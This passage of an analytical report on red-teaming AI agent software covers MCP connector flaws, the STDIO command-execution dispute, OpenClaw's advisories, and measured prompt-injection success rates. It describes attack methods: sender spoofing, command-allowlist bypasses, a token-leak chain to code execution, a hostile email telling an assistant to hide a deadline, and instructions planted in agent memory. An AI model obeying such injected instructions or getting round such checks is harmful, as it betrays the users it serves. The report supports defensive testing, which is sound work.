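Individual connectors rarely have many recorded flaws. Of the 45 connectors in Shi and colleagues' data, at least 37 had exactly one. The most affected connector in He and colleagues' data, Anthropic's mcp-server-git, had three.

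Eight of the 53 flaws were in a connector that already had one. If the flaws were scattered at random over 10,000 connectors, we would expect almost no such repeats. The repeats may reflect bad code, or researchers may just look harder at popular connectors.

Reporting rules can also keep flaws from being recorded. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* for its reference connectors describes them as educational examples and excludes their repository from vulnerability reports. All three flaws in mcp-server-git, one of those connectors, still received CVEs. A developer who copies an example into a real product can also copy its flaws, including unrecorded ones.

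The vulnerabilities cluster much more clearly by weakness type. Command injection accounts for 27 of Shi and colleagues' 53 vulnerabilities, and path traversal for another nine. In 43 of the 53, the connector passes untrusted input to a sensitive operation without adequate checks. The pattern is similar in the study by He and colleagues, where command injection, path traversal and remote code execution make up 16 of the 24 cases. By contrast, no single weakness type dominated the 295 GitHub advisories for LLM software in general.

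Access control problems rank higher in the scans than in Shi and colleagues' data, where only six of the 53 vulnerabilities are cases of unauthorised access. Authentication was the most common problem in Padilla's audit, and three of the five most common types in Kumar and colleagues' code analysis concern authentication or authorisation. CVEs may not cover many of these problems, just as they don't for inference servers left open without a login. A tester should therefore check both who can call each tool and what the tool does with its arguments.

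Kumar and colleagues argue that weaknesses combine into chains. They report that 87% of the connectors with tool weaknesses, such as injection, also had protocol weaknesses, such as missing authorisation. But missing authorisation alone appeared in 154 of the 191 connectors with findings (81%), so the 87% is only slightly higher than we would expect if the two kinds of weakness were unrelated. An attacker could still combine them, but the overlap is weak evidence that one makes the other more likely.

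Shared software development kits (SDKs) also cause vulnerabilities to cluster. Five of He and colleagues' 24 vulnerabilities were in SDKs, two of them in MCP's official TypeScript kit. One left connectors open to DNS rebinding, in which a malicious website changes the network address behind its name so that a visitor's browser contacts a program on the visitor's machine. The kit's developers turned on protection in version 1.24.0, but a connector built with an older version may still be vulnerable. The flaw has a single entry in the CVE list, regardless of how many connectors inherited it.

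### The dispute over STDIO

Whether MCP itself has a serious flaw depends on how one views its STDIO transport. To start a local connector, the client runs a command from its configuration. If the command doesn't start a working MCP server, the client reports an error, but only after the command has run.

GPT Researcher, an AI research tool, let users add their own connectors. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, OX Security noticed that any command a user entered while adding one ran on the server. OX first suspected an adapter made by LangChain, then traced the behaviour to Anthropic's original MCP code. The official kits for Python, TypeScript, Java and Rust all behave this way.

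This does little harm when developers write the configuration on their own laptops, where they can already run commands. It becomes dangerous when an application lets someone else write the configuration. OX found web forms that accepted commands from users. It also found that an injected prompt could make some coding assistants change their own settings. LiteLLM's connector-test flaw followed the same pattern.

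OX says its researchers ran commands on six production platforms. It lists ten affected products with CVEs, although two share a CVE number, possibly by mistake. Xakep reported that only three of the flaws had patches when OX published its findings.

OX argues that every developer who uses the official kits inherits the flaw and that Anthropic could protect them all with one change. It proposes that the kits should run only commands declared in a manifest or on an approved list. Anthropic declined to change the design and told OX, "We do not consider this a valid security vulnerability", because the user must approve the edit to the configuration file. LangChain also called the behaviour expected. Anthropic later added a warning about STDIO to its security policy and said that developers are responsible for using it safely.

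The Model Context Protocol project's security policy does not count attacks between a client and its local connector as vulnerabilities, since both may run with the same privileges. Cantina, a security company, quotes maintainers' notes from March 2026 that describe STDIO as "arbitrary local binary execution". Cantina adds that clients with one-click installation must show the exact command and get the user's approval.

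The security company ARMO defends the design, according to Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE*, arguing that using STDIO is no more dangerous than installing an ordinary software package and that teams should vet connectors as they vet other dependencies. Patch Day Alert replies that the kits run a command before checking anything, and that this default has led to the same flaw in many products.

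Anthropic's position is reasonable for a coding assistant that asks before changing its settings. It does not fit a web form well, because a stranger may enter the command without the machine owner's approval. Six of OX's ten products let users enter commands through a web interface. But OX goes too far in suggesting that every project built on the kits is exposed. An attacker cannot use this behaviour against a project that starts only fixed connectors and does not let outsiders edit the configuration.

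OX's own results also cast doubt on one of its proposed fixes, restricting users to an approved list of programs. Upsonic and Flowise already did this, but the researchers bypassed both lists by passing a command as an option to an approved program. Running only commands from a trusted manifest would be a stronger defence, though it would probably make custom connectors harder to add.

Under the CVE Program's rules, the number of vulnerabilities depends on whether products can use a shared function securely. Anthropic's view therefore implies many flaws in many products, while OX's implies one flaw in the protocol. CVEs have so far gone to individual products, in line with Anthropic's view, but not consistently. Xakep reports that Windsurf was the only coding assistant to get a CVE, because the other vendors considered the problem a known issue.

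Either view adds little to the count for connectors themselves, because most of the products on OX's list start or manage connectors, and an analyst would probably classify them as gateways, agent frameworks or coding tools. Under both views, a tester's job is to find every place where someone can set the command that starts a connector and check who has access to it.

### Sampling many connectors with few known flaws each

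The confirmed flaws suggest that a very large number of connectors have a few flaws each. Shi and colleagues' data contain an average of 1.2 flaws per affected connector, compared with 10.4 per project for the front ends in Wang and colleagues' data. But front ends may contain far more code, and bounty hunters had searched them heavily. Many connectors have probably had no serious testing, so later searches may find more flaws in each.

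If flaws are this spread out, a thorough test of a few connectors will miss most of them. Suppose a company uses 60 connectors, six of which have a serious flaw, and a red team tests ten at random. Even if the team catches every flaw in those ten, it will find one of the six flawed connectors on average, and it has a 32% chance of finding none. Finding no flaws in ten connectors would be weak evidence that the other 50 are safe.

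Some checks are quick enough to run on all 60 connectors. A tester can try to list and call each connector's tools without logging in, record what its credentials allow, and note which kit and version it uses. If several connectors share a kit, one detailed test of the kit may reveal a flaw that affects all of them.

The slower search for injection flaws should start with the tools that can do the most damage. Shi and colleagues classified 1,856 tools from 100 popular connectors and found that 33% accessed the web, databases, files or a command line. These tools appeared in many kinds of product, so testers should choose tools by what they do rather than by product type. Tool descriptions are a useful first guide, but testers should check them against the code because they can be incomplete or misleading.

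The tester also needs an up-to-date list of connectors. Of the 464 public connectors that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 (42%) were unreachable three days later. Connectors inside a company probably change more slowly, but employees may still add new ones during a test lasting several weeks.

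## Inside one agent runtime: the OpenClaw advisories

Tool connectors are mostly small programs with one or two known flaws each, while the agent runtime that calls them is usually one large program. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, is a runtime with an unusually long public record of security advisories. It received 470 between 31 January and 15 April 2026, or about six a day. By comparison, the earlier count by component covered 529 flaws in 77 LLM projects over two years.

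*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorts the advisories by the part of the program at fault and gives counts for February and April. Comparing the two counts shows whether the parts with the most flaws in February also had the most new ones by April.

### How OpenClaw handles a message

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released OpenClaw in November 2025 as a weekend project called Clawdbot, according to Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) in *ASTELD*. Users message it on WhatsApp, Telegram or another messaging service, and it runs commands, edits files and browses the web on their computer. It took the name OpenClaw on 29 January 2026 and gained 60,000 GitHub stars within four days. The first advisory came two days after the renaming, when the code was already two months old, so the advisory record starts when people began looking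 for vulnerabilities.

A message first reaches a channel adapter, the code that connects OpenClaw to one messaging platform. The adapter checks the sender against a list of permitted people and passes the message to OpenClaw's gateway, a local server that carries messages between the program's parts and checks their credentials. This gateway has a different job from model gateways such as LiteLLM. The agent core then builds a prompt and sends it to a model. The prompt can include skills, installable instruction files that anyone may publish.

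When the model requests a tool, the core either runs it directly or sends the request back through the gateway to a process on the user's machine. Before running a command, that process checks it against the command policy, which allows listed commands and prompts the user about others. Some tools run inside a container, which should isolate them from the rest of the computer.

### Four surfaces and their recurring mistakes

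Suwansathit and colleagues divide OpenClaw into ten attack surfaces, meaning places where an attacker can interact with it.

| Attack surface | February count | Added by 15 April | Total | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 40 | 81 | 121 | 25.7% |
| Message channels | 35 | 84 | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command policy | 46 | 31 | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool dispatch | 40 | 29 | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container | 17 | 22 | 39 | 8.3% |
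| Skills and plugins | 7 | 21 | 28 | 6.0% |
| Context window (the text the model reads) | 5 | 6 | 11 | 2.3% |
| Host operating system | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.6% |
| Connection to the model provider | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.4% |
| Messages between agents | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.2% |
| Total | 190 | 280 | 470 | 100% |

The first four surfaces hold 386 of the 470 advisories, or 82%. The gateway also has the most severe advisories, 7 critical and 47 high. Many of its flaws come from accepting what a connecting program claims about itself. Li and colleagues describe one in which a program could claim administrator rights without the gateway verifying them. In another, a malicious web page could connect to the gateway on the visitor's own computer and steal its access token, because the developers had assumed local connections were legitimate.

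The same flaw appeared in the message channels for many platforms. In 13 of the 35 channel advisories in the February count, an adapter recognised permitted senders by a name that another user could adopt. Nextcloud Talk, for example, gives each user a permanent ID and a display name. If an OpenClaw owner permitted "alice", any other user could change their display name to "alice" and give the assistant orders. Telegram usernames had a similar problem, because a user can give one up and a stranger can claim it. OpenClaw's developers had written a test to confirm that matching by username worked, and when they fixed the flaw, they kept the test but reversed its expected result.

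Another 10 channel advisories concern adapters that accepted messages without properly checking that the platform had sent them. The remaining 12 involve leaked credentials or hostile content that reached the agent. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that one shared function for identifying senders would have prevented all 13 name-matching flaws. If so, the 13 flaws share one root cause, a design failure, even though each adapter needed its own repair.

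The command policy compares the text of a command with a list, but the shell that runs the command can interpret that text differently. For example, it may join a word split across two lines or accept a shortened form of a forbidden option. A permitted program may also contain many smaller programs, including another shell. The developers fixed three such bypasses as separate bugs between 22 and 24 February. GitLab's *GHSA-796m-2973-wc5q* (2026), an advisory from March, describes another, in which the policy checked a harmless command wrapped in a second command, but the computer ran something else. Suwansathit and colleagues suggest starting permitted programs directly, without a shell, which would remove this mismatch.

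An attacker gains less from bypassing the policy when the user has already relaxed it. Li and colleagues cite a Microsoft assessment that found most users choose "allow always" for convenience. A red team should therefore check how a company has configured the approval system before trying to defeat it.

Tool dispatch, which carries out the model's requests, often runs its checks at the wrong time. Eight of the 40 advisories in the February count involve path traversal, where the program checked that a file was in a permitted folder, then followed a link out of that folder. In seven others, it checked the size of data only after allocating memory for it. Seven more concern network filters that blocked a forbidden address written in one notation but missed it in another.

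Checks on identity and permission fail across several of these surfaces, and the types of weakness reflect this. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, built a benchmark called OpenClawBench from 446 OpenClaw advisories. Incorrect authorisation was the most common type, with 77 advisories, while command injection had only 30. In the connectors that Shi and colleagues studied, command injection made up about half of the flaws. A tester who moves from connectors to a runtime should therefore spend more time on authorisation.

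### What the February count predicted

In February, the command policy had the most advisories, with 46 of 190 (24.2%). At that share, it would have received about 68 of the next 280. It received 31 (11%), a gap too large for chance to explain easily. The channels and the gateway together had 39% of the February advisories and received 165 of the new ones (59%). The channels, which ranked fourth in February, gained the most.

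As a group, the top four surfaces were much more stable, accounting for 85% of the advisories in February and 80% of the new ones. A team that spread its work across all four would have covered far more of the new advisories than one that focused on the surface with the most in February, which produced 11% of them.

The command policy may have dropped in the advisory counts because the developers repaired it, because researchers had already found its easier flaws, or because researchers turned to other parts. As in the telephone studies, nobody recorded how much effort went into each part, so we can't tell from the counts which of these explanations apply.

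OpenClawBench divides its advisories at 1 April, which allows a similar check by type of weakness. Incorrect authorisation remained the most common type, although the leading surface had changed. It accounted for 40 of the 229 earlier advisories and 37 of the 217 later ones, or about 17% each time. Path traversal fell from 24 to 7 and command injection from 20 to 10. The fall in command injection fits the command policy's smaller share of new reports.

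### How much the counting method matters

The ranking of surfaces depends heavily on where Suwansathit and colleagues drew the boundaries between them. They treat 15 channel adapters as one surface, although the developers wrote each adapter separately. The 119 channel advisories average about eight per adapter, so if each adapter counted as its own component, the command policy would probably rank second. Li and colleagues divide OpenClaw's flaws into six quite different categories, with none for channels, and split command-execution flaws between approval bypasses and mistakes specific to one operating system.

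Suwansathit and colleagues also don't report whether a second reader would have sorted the advisories the same way. They don't say how much code is behind each surface either, so the table can't show which surface has the most flaws per line of code.

It is also unclear who searched for these vulnerabilities. Suwansathit and colleagues describe the first 73 advisories, filed by 16 February, as a coordinated audit, but elsewhere they apply the same description to all 190 in the February count. The published credits suggest a less coordinated effort. In *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*, Fort checked the credits on those 73 and found that his own company, AISLE, had reported 15. The next largest contributor had reported nine, and many others had reported fewer. AISLE sells automated vulnerability discovery and published these counts to advertise its lead, but they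 still show that no single team dominated.

Even so, one finder's methods can affect an early count. Fort writes that most of AISLE's findings involve ways past access controls.

The early reports were also more severe. About two-thirds of the first 73 had a high or critical rating, compared with a third of the 446 in OpenClawBench, which covers advisories up to mid-May. Researchers may have found the worst flaws first, or they may have started reporting less serious ones once the project had a working disclosure process. Either way, many late advisories for a surface don't necessarily mean much added risk.

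The number of records also depends on the database. Li and colleagues report that public trackers listed more than 100 advisories and more than 10 CVEs for OpenClaw by April, far fewer than the 470 on GitHub. Some flaws have two records. GitLab's *GHSA-ggm6-h3mx-cmmp* (2026) is a withdrawn duplicate of an earlier advisory about the command policy, and Suwansathit and colleagues do not say whether their count excludes such duplicates.

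The count of 28 for skills and plugins is probably the most misleading guide to harm. It covers flaws in how OpenClaw installs and loads them, and leaves out most malicious skills, whose publishers may not need a coding flaw to do harm. Li and colleagues report that investigators eventually identified 1,184 malicious skills in OpenClaw's public marketplace, ClawHub. One group used fake error messages to persuade users to install a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

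### How smaller flaws combine into a severe one

Suwansathit and colleagues trace one combination of flaws through the developers' fixes. Some of OpenClaw's tools accepted an optional gateway address, and the program would connect to whatever address the model supplied. It sent its access token when it connected, so an attacker who controlled the server at that address could collect the token and log in to the real gateway as an authorised operator. Operators could rewrite the command policy's list of allowed programs, so the attacker could add a program to the list and have it run on the user's computer.

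The attacker first needs to influence a single tool call, which a prompt injection might achieve. Each flaw was rated moderate or high, but together they gave control of the machine. The paper refers to three advisories but cites only two, one of which covers two of the three fixes. It reconstructs the chain from code changes and does not report running the complete attack, so it may have missed some practical obstacle.

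Testing each part separately could easily miss this. A tester assigned to the tools would notice a connection to an unexpected address but, without knowing what the token allows, might rate it as a minor leak. A tester assigned to the command policy would start with an operator's login and might assume that operators are supposed to edit the list. CVSS scores also rate each flaw separately, so they can miss the combined risk, as with the LiteLLM and Starlette flaws.

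Ten surfaces can form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, which is too many to test one by one. Testers can narrow them down by listing what one part holds and another relies on, such as tokens, approvals and stored instructions, and asking who can read or change each one. OpenClaw's memory files belong on that list. Li and colleagues describe how a malicious skill could write instructions into them that OpenClaw would load every time it started.

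Fixing one flaw breaks the chain it belongs to, but the remaining flaws may form other chains. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that OpenClaw needs a checkpoint that sees each request together with its origin. The developers have done something like this for messages between agents. OpenClaw used to store these messages as if the user had typed them, so an attacker who controlled one agent could give orders to another. It now labels each message with its source. The label helps only if the model or a later check uses it, which a tester would have to confirm.

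Tests of whole agents also show that their parts affect one another. In *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran 205 attack tests on OpenClaw and five related products. With the same model, Kimi-K2.5, attempts to move from one computer to another succeeded 8% of the time in OpenClaw and 67% in KimiClaw, a hosted service built on OpenClaw. Those percentages would fit one and eight successes in 12 tests each, so the exact gap is uncertain, but it is large enough to suggest that a safety result for a model or a runtime may not carry over when either is combined with something else.

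### Can past advisories find the next ones?

Zhang and colleagues used OpenClaw's advisories to test whether rules based on old flaws could detect new ones. They collected all 602 advisories published by 15 May. They dropped 130 because they could not recover the code change that fixed the flaw, and 26 because the change involved no JavaScript or TypeScript that their tools could scan. The remaining 446 make up OpenClawBench. In an appendix, they report only 365 advisories with a recorded fix and do not explain how this fits with the 446.

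The researchers used the 229 advisories published before 1 April to write ClawAudit, a set of rules for two existing code scanners. Semgrep searches source code for patterns, and CodeQL turns the code into a database and runs queries on it. The researchers finished the rules before collecting the 217 later advisories, then tested the rules on those advisories once. Most of the older forecasting studies did not test on later data in this way. The table shows recall, the share of known flaws that a scanner detects.

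| Scanner and rules | Earlier advisories (229) | Later advisories (217) |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep, standard rules | 25.3% | 21.7% |
| Semgrep with ClawAudit | 65.5% | 66.8% |
| CodeQL, standard rules | 12.2% | 13.8% |
| CodeQL with ClawAudit | 79.0% | 75.1% |

ClawAudit's rules did about as well on the later advisories as on those they came from, which suggests that OpenClaw's developers kept making similar mistakes. The standard rules did badly partly because they were written for ordinary web applications. For example, standard Semgrep detected none of the 15 flaws in which OpenClaw followed a file link it should have rejected, while ClawAudit's rules detected 13. The evidence all comes from one program, so it does not show that ClawAudit's rules would work on another runtime.

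The recall figures may also be too high. Zhang and colleagues counted a flaw as detected if the scanner raised any alert in any file that the repair changed. On a version of OpenClaw from June, Semgrep with ClawAudit raised 3,473 alerts across 16,433 files, or about one for every five files. If a fifth of all files contained an alert, a repair that changed five files would have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of changing at least one file with an alert, even if the alerts had nothing to do with the flaws.

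That example probably overstates the role of luck, because several alerts often fall in the same file. The paper also does not report how many files a typical repair changed. Running the rules on files that developers changed for reasons unrelated to security would give a proper baseline, but the benchmark does not include this comparison.

Most of the alerts on the June version were false. One reviewer checked 25 from each scanner and judged three of each 25 to be correct, a precision of 12%. With a sample of 50, the true figure could plausibly be from 6% to 24%. "Correct" meant only that the code matched the weakness the rule describes, so some of the six correct alerts may not be exploitable. At ten minutes per alert, a tester would need about 580 hours to read all of Semgrep's alerts.

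A red team could save time by starting with the narrower rules. All six correct alerts came from rules that look for something specific, such as a login function that allows access by default, rather than from the broad rules that raised the most alerts. But the reviewer checked too few alerts per rule to justify skipping the broad rules.

ClawAudit does worst when safe and unsafe code look alike. For example, nothing in the code shows that a list of forbidden addresses is missing an entry. The rules detected only 38% to 50% of such flaws. They also mostly examine one function at a time, so they might flag a single link in a chain like the one through the gateway, but a person would still have to work out that the links connect.

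The same data could show whether OpenClaw's flaws cluster in a few files, as Mozilla's did. Zhang and colleagues say they have released a list of the files each repair changed, but their paper gives no counts by file. A useful count would separate the files repaired before 1 April from those repaired afterwards, and would allow for repairs that touch several files. A red team could use it to decide whether to reread the files with the longest history of repairs or look for the same mistakes elsewhere in the code.

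## The model and its prompts

Only 11 of OpenClaw's 470 advisories concern the context window, the text its model reads. Models are rare in other vulnerability lists too, mainly because CVE rules suit faulty code better than a model that follows instructions it shouldn't. Developers still test models heavily. An Anthropic system card (the report a developer publishes on a model's abilities and risks) describes testing for prompt injection with an outside benchmark, a live bug bounty, and adaptive attacks on agents that write code, operate a computer and browse the web. Google says it continuously searches for new attacks on the AI features of its Workspace office software.

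### Instructions and data in one channel

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. One email, disguised as marketing, tells the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the user sees an ordinary summary and may miss the deadline.

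Before the model reads anything, the agent runtime joins the system prompt, the user's request and the emails into one sequence of tokens, with markers showing where each part begins. In a conventional program, a parser uses fixed rules to decide which characters are commands before anything runs, but a language model has no such step. The markers are themselves tokens, and any token can influence the output. Developers train the model to give the system prompt and the user more authority than an email, an ordering known as the instruction hierarchy. This makes the model less likely to follow instructions in the email, but the email can still affect the output because the model has to read it to summarise it.

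A strict separation would also get some requests wrong. If a user asks the assistant to work through a to-do list in a shared document, the document's text should guide what the assistant does. Whether the assistant should follow a given sentence depends on what the user wants, which a parser cannot determine.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) attributes every tool-based attack it covers to agents adding tool results to the prompt without marking them as untrusted. Chu concludes that a defence without such labels treats only symptoms. Labels probably help, but they are not enough. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) put hostile instructions inside tool results in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, and every model they tested still followed some of them.

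### What developers can and cannot repair

Developers can locate a coding flaw, such as OpenClaw's matching of senders by username, then patch it and test whether the patch worked.

Prompt injection can't be traced to one place in the model, because the behaviour comes from billions of weights acting together. Retraining changes the odds that an attack works, but repeating an old attack is an unreliable way to test the change. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models and found that many failed the second time, though at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. If an old attack fails once after an update, a tester therefore can't tell whether the update stopped it, and a reworded version might still succeed.

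Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that no model is completely immune to prompt injection and that it aims to make attacks harder and costlier. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

The software around the model is easier to repair than the model itself. Besides training the model and filtering out hostile text, developers can restrict what an agent may do after reading untrusted text. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* mentions one such design, Microsoft's FIDES, which controls how information flows through an agent. Such a rule might stop an agent from sending mail without approval after it has read a stranger's email. Testers can check the rule like any other code, but it would also interrupt legitimate tasks, such as forwarding a new supplier's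 invoice to the accounts team.

### How often attacks succeed

Developers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attacks or test scenarios in which the model does what the attacker wanted. If a test allows 15 attempts per scenario, the attacker needs only one to work. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes attack success rates from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, measured on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan.

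| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

Anthropic published this comparison, and its own model came first. Developers may also have trained some models on similar attacks. Reflection trained its open model on prompt-injection scenarios from Gray Swan, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Dziemian and colleagues also gave developers the attacks that had worked on their models. Training on familiar attacks can make a model better at resisting those attacks than new ones.

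Success rates also depend on the agent's task. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the rate reached 78.6% without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them. The Decoder reports a 0% success rate against Opus 5 as a browser agent across 129 scenarios. The true rate could still be as high as 2.3%, based on a rough statistical rule that sets the upper limit at three divided by the number of trials when none succeeds.

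An independent test gives higher figures for one recent model. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested attacks on five models that produced compliance documents. The attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5, 55.8% against the much older GPT-4o, and 84% to 90% against three small open models. Attempts to override Sonnet 5's instructions never worked, and attempts to extract data worked 2% of the time. Some other type of attack must have succeeded more than 10.7% of the time, so a company should check the rate for the attacks that would hurt it most.

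Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind used an automated attacker that adapted after each failure. They ran it on 100 scenarios per model, with the Gemini models' external defences turned off. An attack counted as successful only if the model made one exact tool call unrelated to the user's request.

| Target model | Broken within 150 attempts | Broken within 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
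| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 99% | 99% |

Most of the tool calls were harmless, so a model that recognises danger might resist a damaging request more often. In a smaller test, the researchers left all of Google's outside defences on for Gemini 3.6 Flash and used a weaker attacker. The attacker broke 6 of 80 scenarios (7.5%) within 25 attempts. The two tests used different scenarios, attackers and limits, so comparing them doesn't show how much the outside defences contributed.

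In a large public competition, Dziemian and colleagues recorded about 272,000 attempted attacks by 464 people on 13 models from 2025. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers regard these as upper limits, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. However, participants usually also had to hide the attack from the user, which would have lowered the rates. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou reports that about one chat in 25 produced a policy violation in an earlier Gray Swan competition.

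### Why a count is the wrong unit

The public competition produced 8,648 successful attacks, but that number is a poor measure of how many vulnerabilities there are. The researchers grouped all the attempts into 27 strategies. Minor variations on a single template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Depending on how a vulnerability is defined, the competition found thousands, a few dozen, or one that many inputs can exploit. More testing would keep adding successful inputs without revealing a new weakness.

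A success rate avoids this problem. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes measuring the rate over many conversation histories, which the attacker does not know in advance.

Even a low rate can become a serious risk over many attempts. PYMNTS describes a 1% success rate in Anthropic's testing as a meaningful risk. For k independent attempts, each with probability p of success, the earlier formula for a break-in through at least one of several flaws becomes

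P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For p = 1% and k = 100, this gives 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The published figures show that real attempts are not independent. The results for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Model | First attempt | Attempts allowed | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
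| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The measured rates are lower than predicted, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of working in 10 of 100 scenarios and no chance in the other 90. The average success rate for one attempt is 1%. After 100 attempts on each scenario, the attacker will almost certainly have broken all ten weak ones. The overall rate is then about 10%, while the formula predicts 63%.

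Attackers who learn from failure can instead raise their success rate per attempt. Attacks on Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts and 34% within 320. A constant rate per attempt would have produced about 26% by 320 attempts, though with only 100 scenarios, chance may explain part of the gap. Reusing what the attacker had learned in earlier scenarios had a larger effect, raising its success rate against Gemini 3.8 Flash within 150 attempts from 65% to 95%.

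A success rate also depends on the attacker. Against Claude Opus 4.5, 0.5% of attempts succeeded in the public competition, but 4.7% of the "very strong" attacks in Gray Swan's benchmark did. Against Gemini 4 Argon, no attack by weaker Gemini models succeeded within 150 attempts, but a copy of Argon succeeded in 13% of scenarios. A rate of zero may therefore mean only that nobody has yet tested the model against a strong enough attacker.

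Researchers also choose what counts as an attempt. In the public competition, participants could try an attack before submitting it to the judges, and 3.2% of all tries succeeded, compared with 12.8% of submissions. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks on closed models and found that testing over several turns can change which model looks safest.

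### Whether testing the model is worth the time

When a red team finds another successful prompt injection, the company learns little. It usually cannot retrain a supplier's model, and blocking one wording leaves many others. A small team also cannot measure a low success rate by hand. If one attempt in 500 works, a tester who makes 50 independent attempts has about a 90% chance of seeing no successes, and could easily conclude that the system is safe.

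But the success rate determines what share of harmful actions the surrounding software must block. Suppose a company wants an attacker with 15 attempts to have at most a 0.1% chance of causing damage. If such an attacker hijacks the model 2% of the time, as in the benchmark for Opus 5, the software must block 95% of the harmful actions. At GPT-5.6 Sol's 20%, it must block 99.5%. These figures assume that the software is equally likely to miss any harmful action, but a skilled attacker would look for the actions it misses.

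The number of hostile messages matters too. An assistant that reads ten hostile emails a day and obeys 0.2% of them will obey one about every 50 days. A company can estimate that number from its mail filters, but it also needs to know how often its own agent obeys such messages.

Published rates are a useful starting point, but they can transfer badly between settings. Opus 4.6's rate was 0% in one setting and 78.6% in another. A red team should therefore test the company's agent with its actual tools, permissions and filters. For most decisions about the surrounding software, it would be enough to run an automated test with enough attempts to tell a rate near 2% from one near 20%. Collecting more successful prompts after that would add little.

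For actions that would be disastrous even once, such as paying a stranger a large sum, the company should assume that an attacker will eventually get the model to attempt them. A tester can then skip the prompt, send the payment request as if the model had written it, and see whether the software stops it. This tests the part the company can repair, and the result does not depend on finding a clever enough prompt.

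### Research attention and severity

Academic research also covers some parts of an agent more than others. Chu sorted 116 papers by seven layers of an agent system and by how long an attack takes to cause harm. Some papers fit several categories, so there were 144 placements. The foundation model had the most, with 32, followed by tool execution with 27. The ecosystem layer, which covers packages, connectors and model files, had 12.

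The slower attacks include instructions that an agent stores and acts on later. In Chu's example, a customer sends a support agent a document with a hidden instruction to approve certain refunds without checks. The agent saves the instruction in its long-term memory and handles the current request normally. Six weeks later, it retrieves the instruction and approves a fraudulent refund, though neither session looks suspicious on its own.

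Chu found only nine placements (6.3%) that combined the two slowest kinds of attack with the top three layers: coordination between agents, the ecosystem and governance. Chu argues that this area contains the most severe threats, so they receive the least research.

The count is low, but it is close to what we would expect if layer and speed were unrelated. The top three layers have 38 of the 144 placements and slow attacks have 39, so about ten placements would combine them (38 × 39 / 144), and Chu found nine. Researchers have paid less attention to the upper layers and to slow attacks, but they have not especially neglected the combination. Chu sorted all the papers alone, and the search excluded most vendor advisories and security conference talks, which may contain some of the missing work.

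The evidence on severity is weaker. Chu supports the severity claim with three examples: secret collusion between agents, corruption of long-term memory, and agents that pursue the wrong goals. In Chu's own scheme, memory corruption belongs to the memory layer, which is outside the neglected area. Chu also points out that these attacks take longest to detect, but the scheme defines slow attacks by that delay, and a slow attack can still do little damage. A comparison of losses from real incidents at each layer would be more convincing. Until someone makes one, a red team should not move hours to the neglected layers based on Chu's severity claim.

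Chu's claim that a defence at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another follows from the assumption that the layers share nothing that a defence could inspect. The claim needs care when applied to prompt injection, which crosses layers because hostile text arrives through a tool and takes effect in the model. Better training can therefore reduce attacks that arrive through tools, as the fall from 5.5% to 2.0% between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 suggests.

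None of the benchmarks in Chu's survey tests attacks that persist from one session to another. Dziemian and colleagues, and Kurakin and colleagues, also measured only the agent's next turn after it read the hostile text. An agent with a low published attack success rate could therefore still save an outsider's instruction and follow it weeks later. To check for this, a tester can plant a harmless instruction in a document, let the agent read it, and see whether the instruction appears in the agent's memory or changes its behaviour in a new session.

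## How to divide a red team's hours

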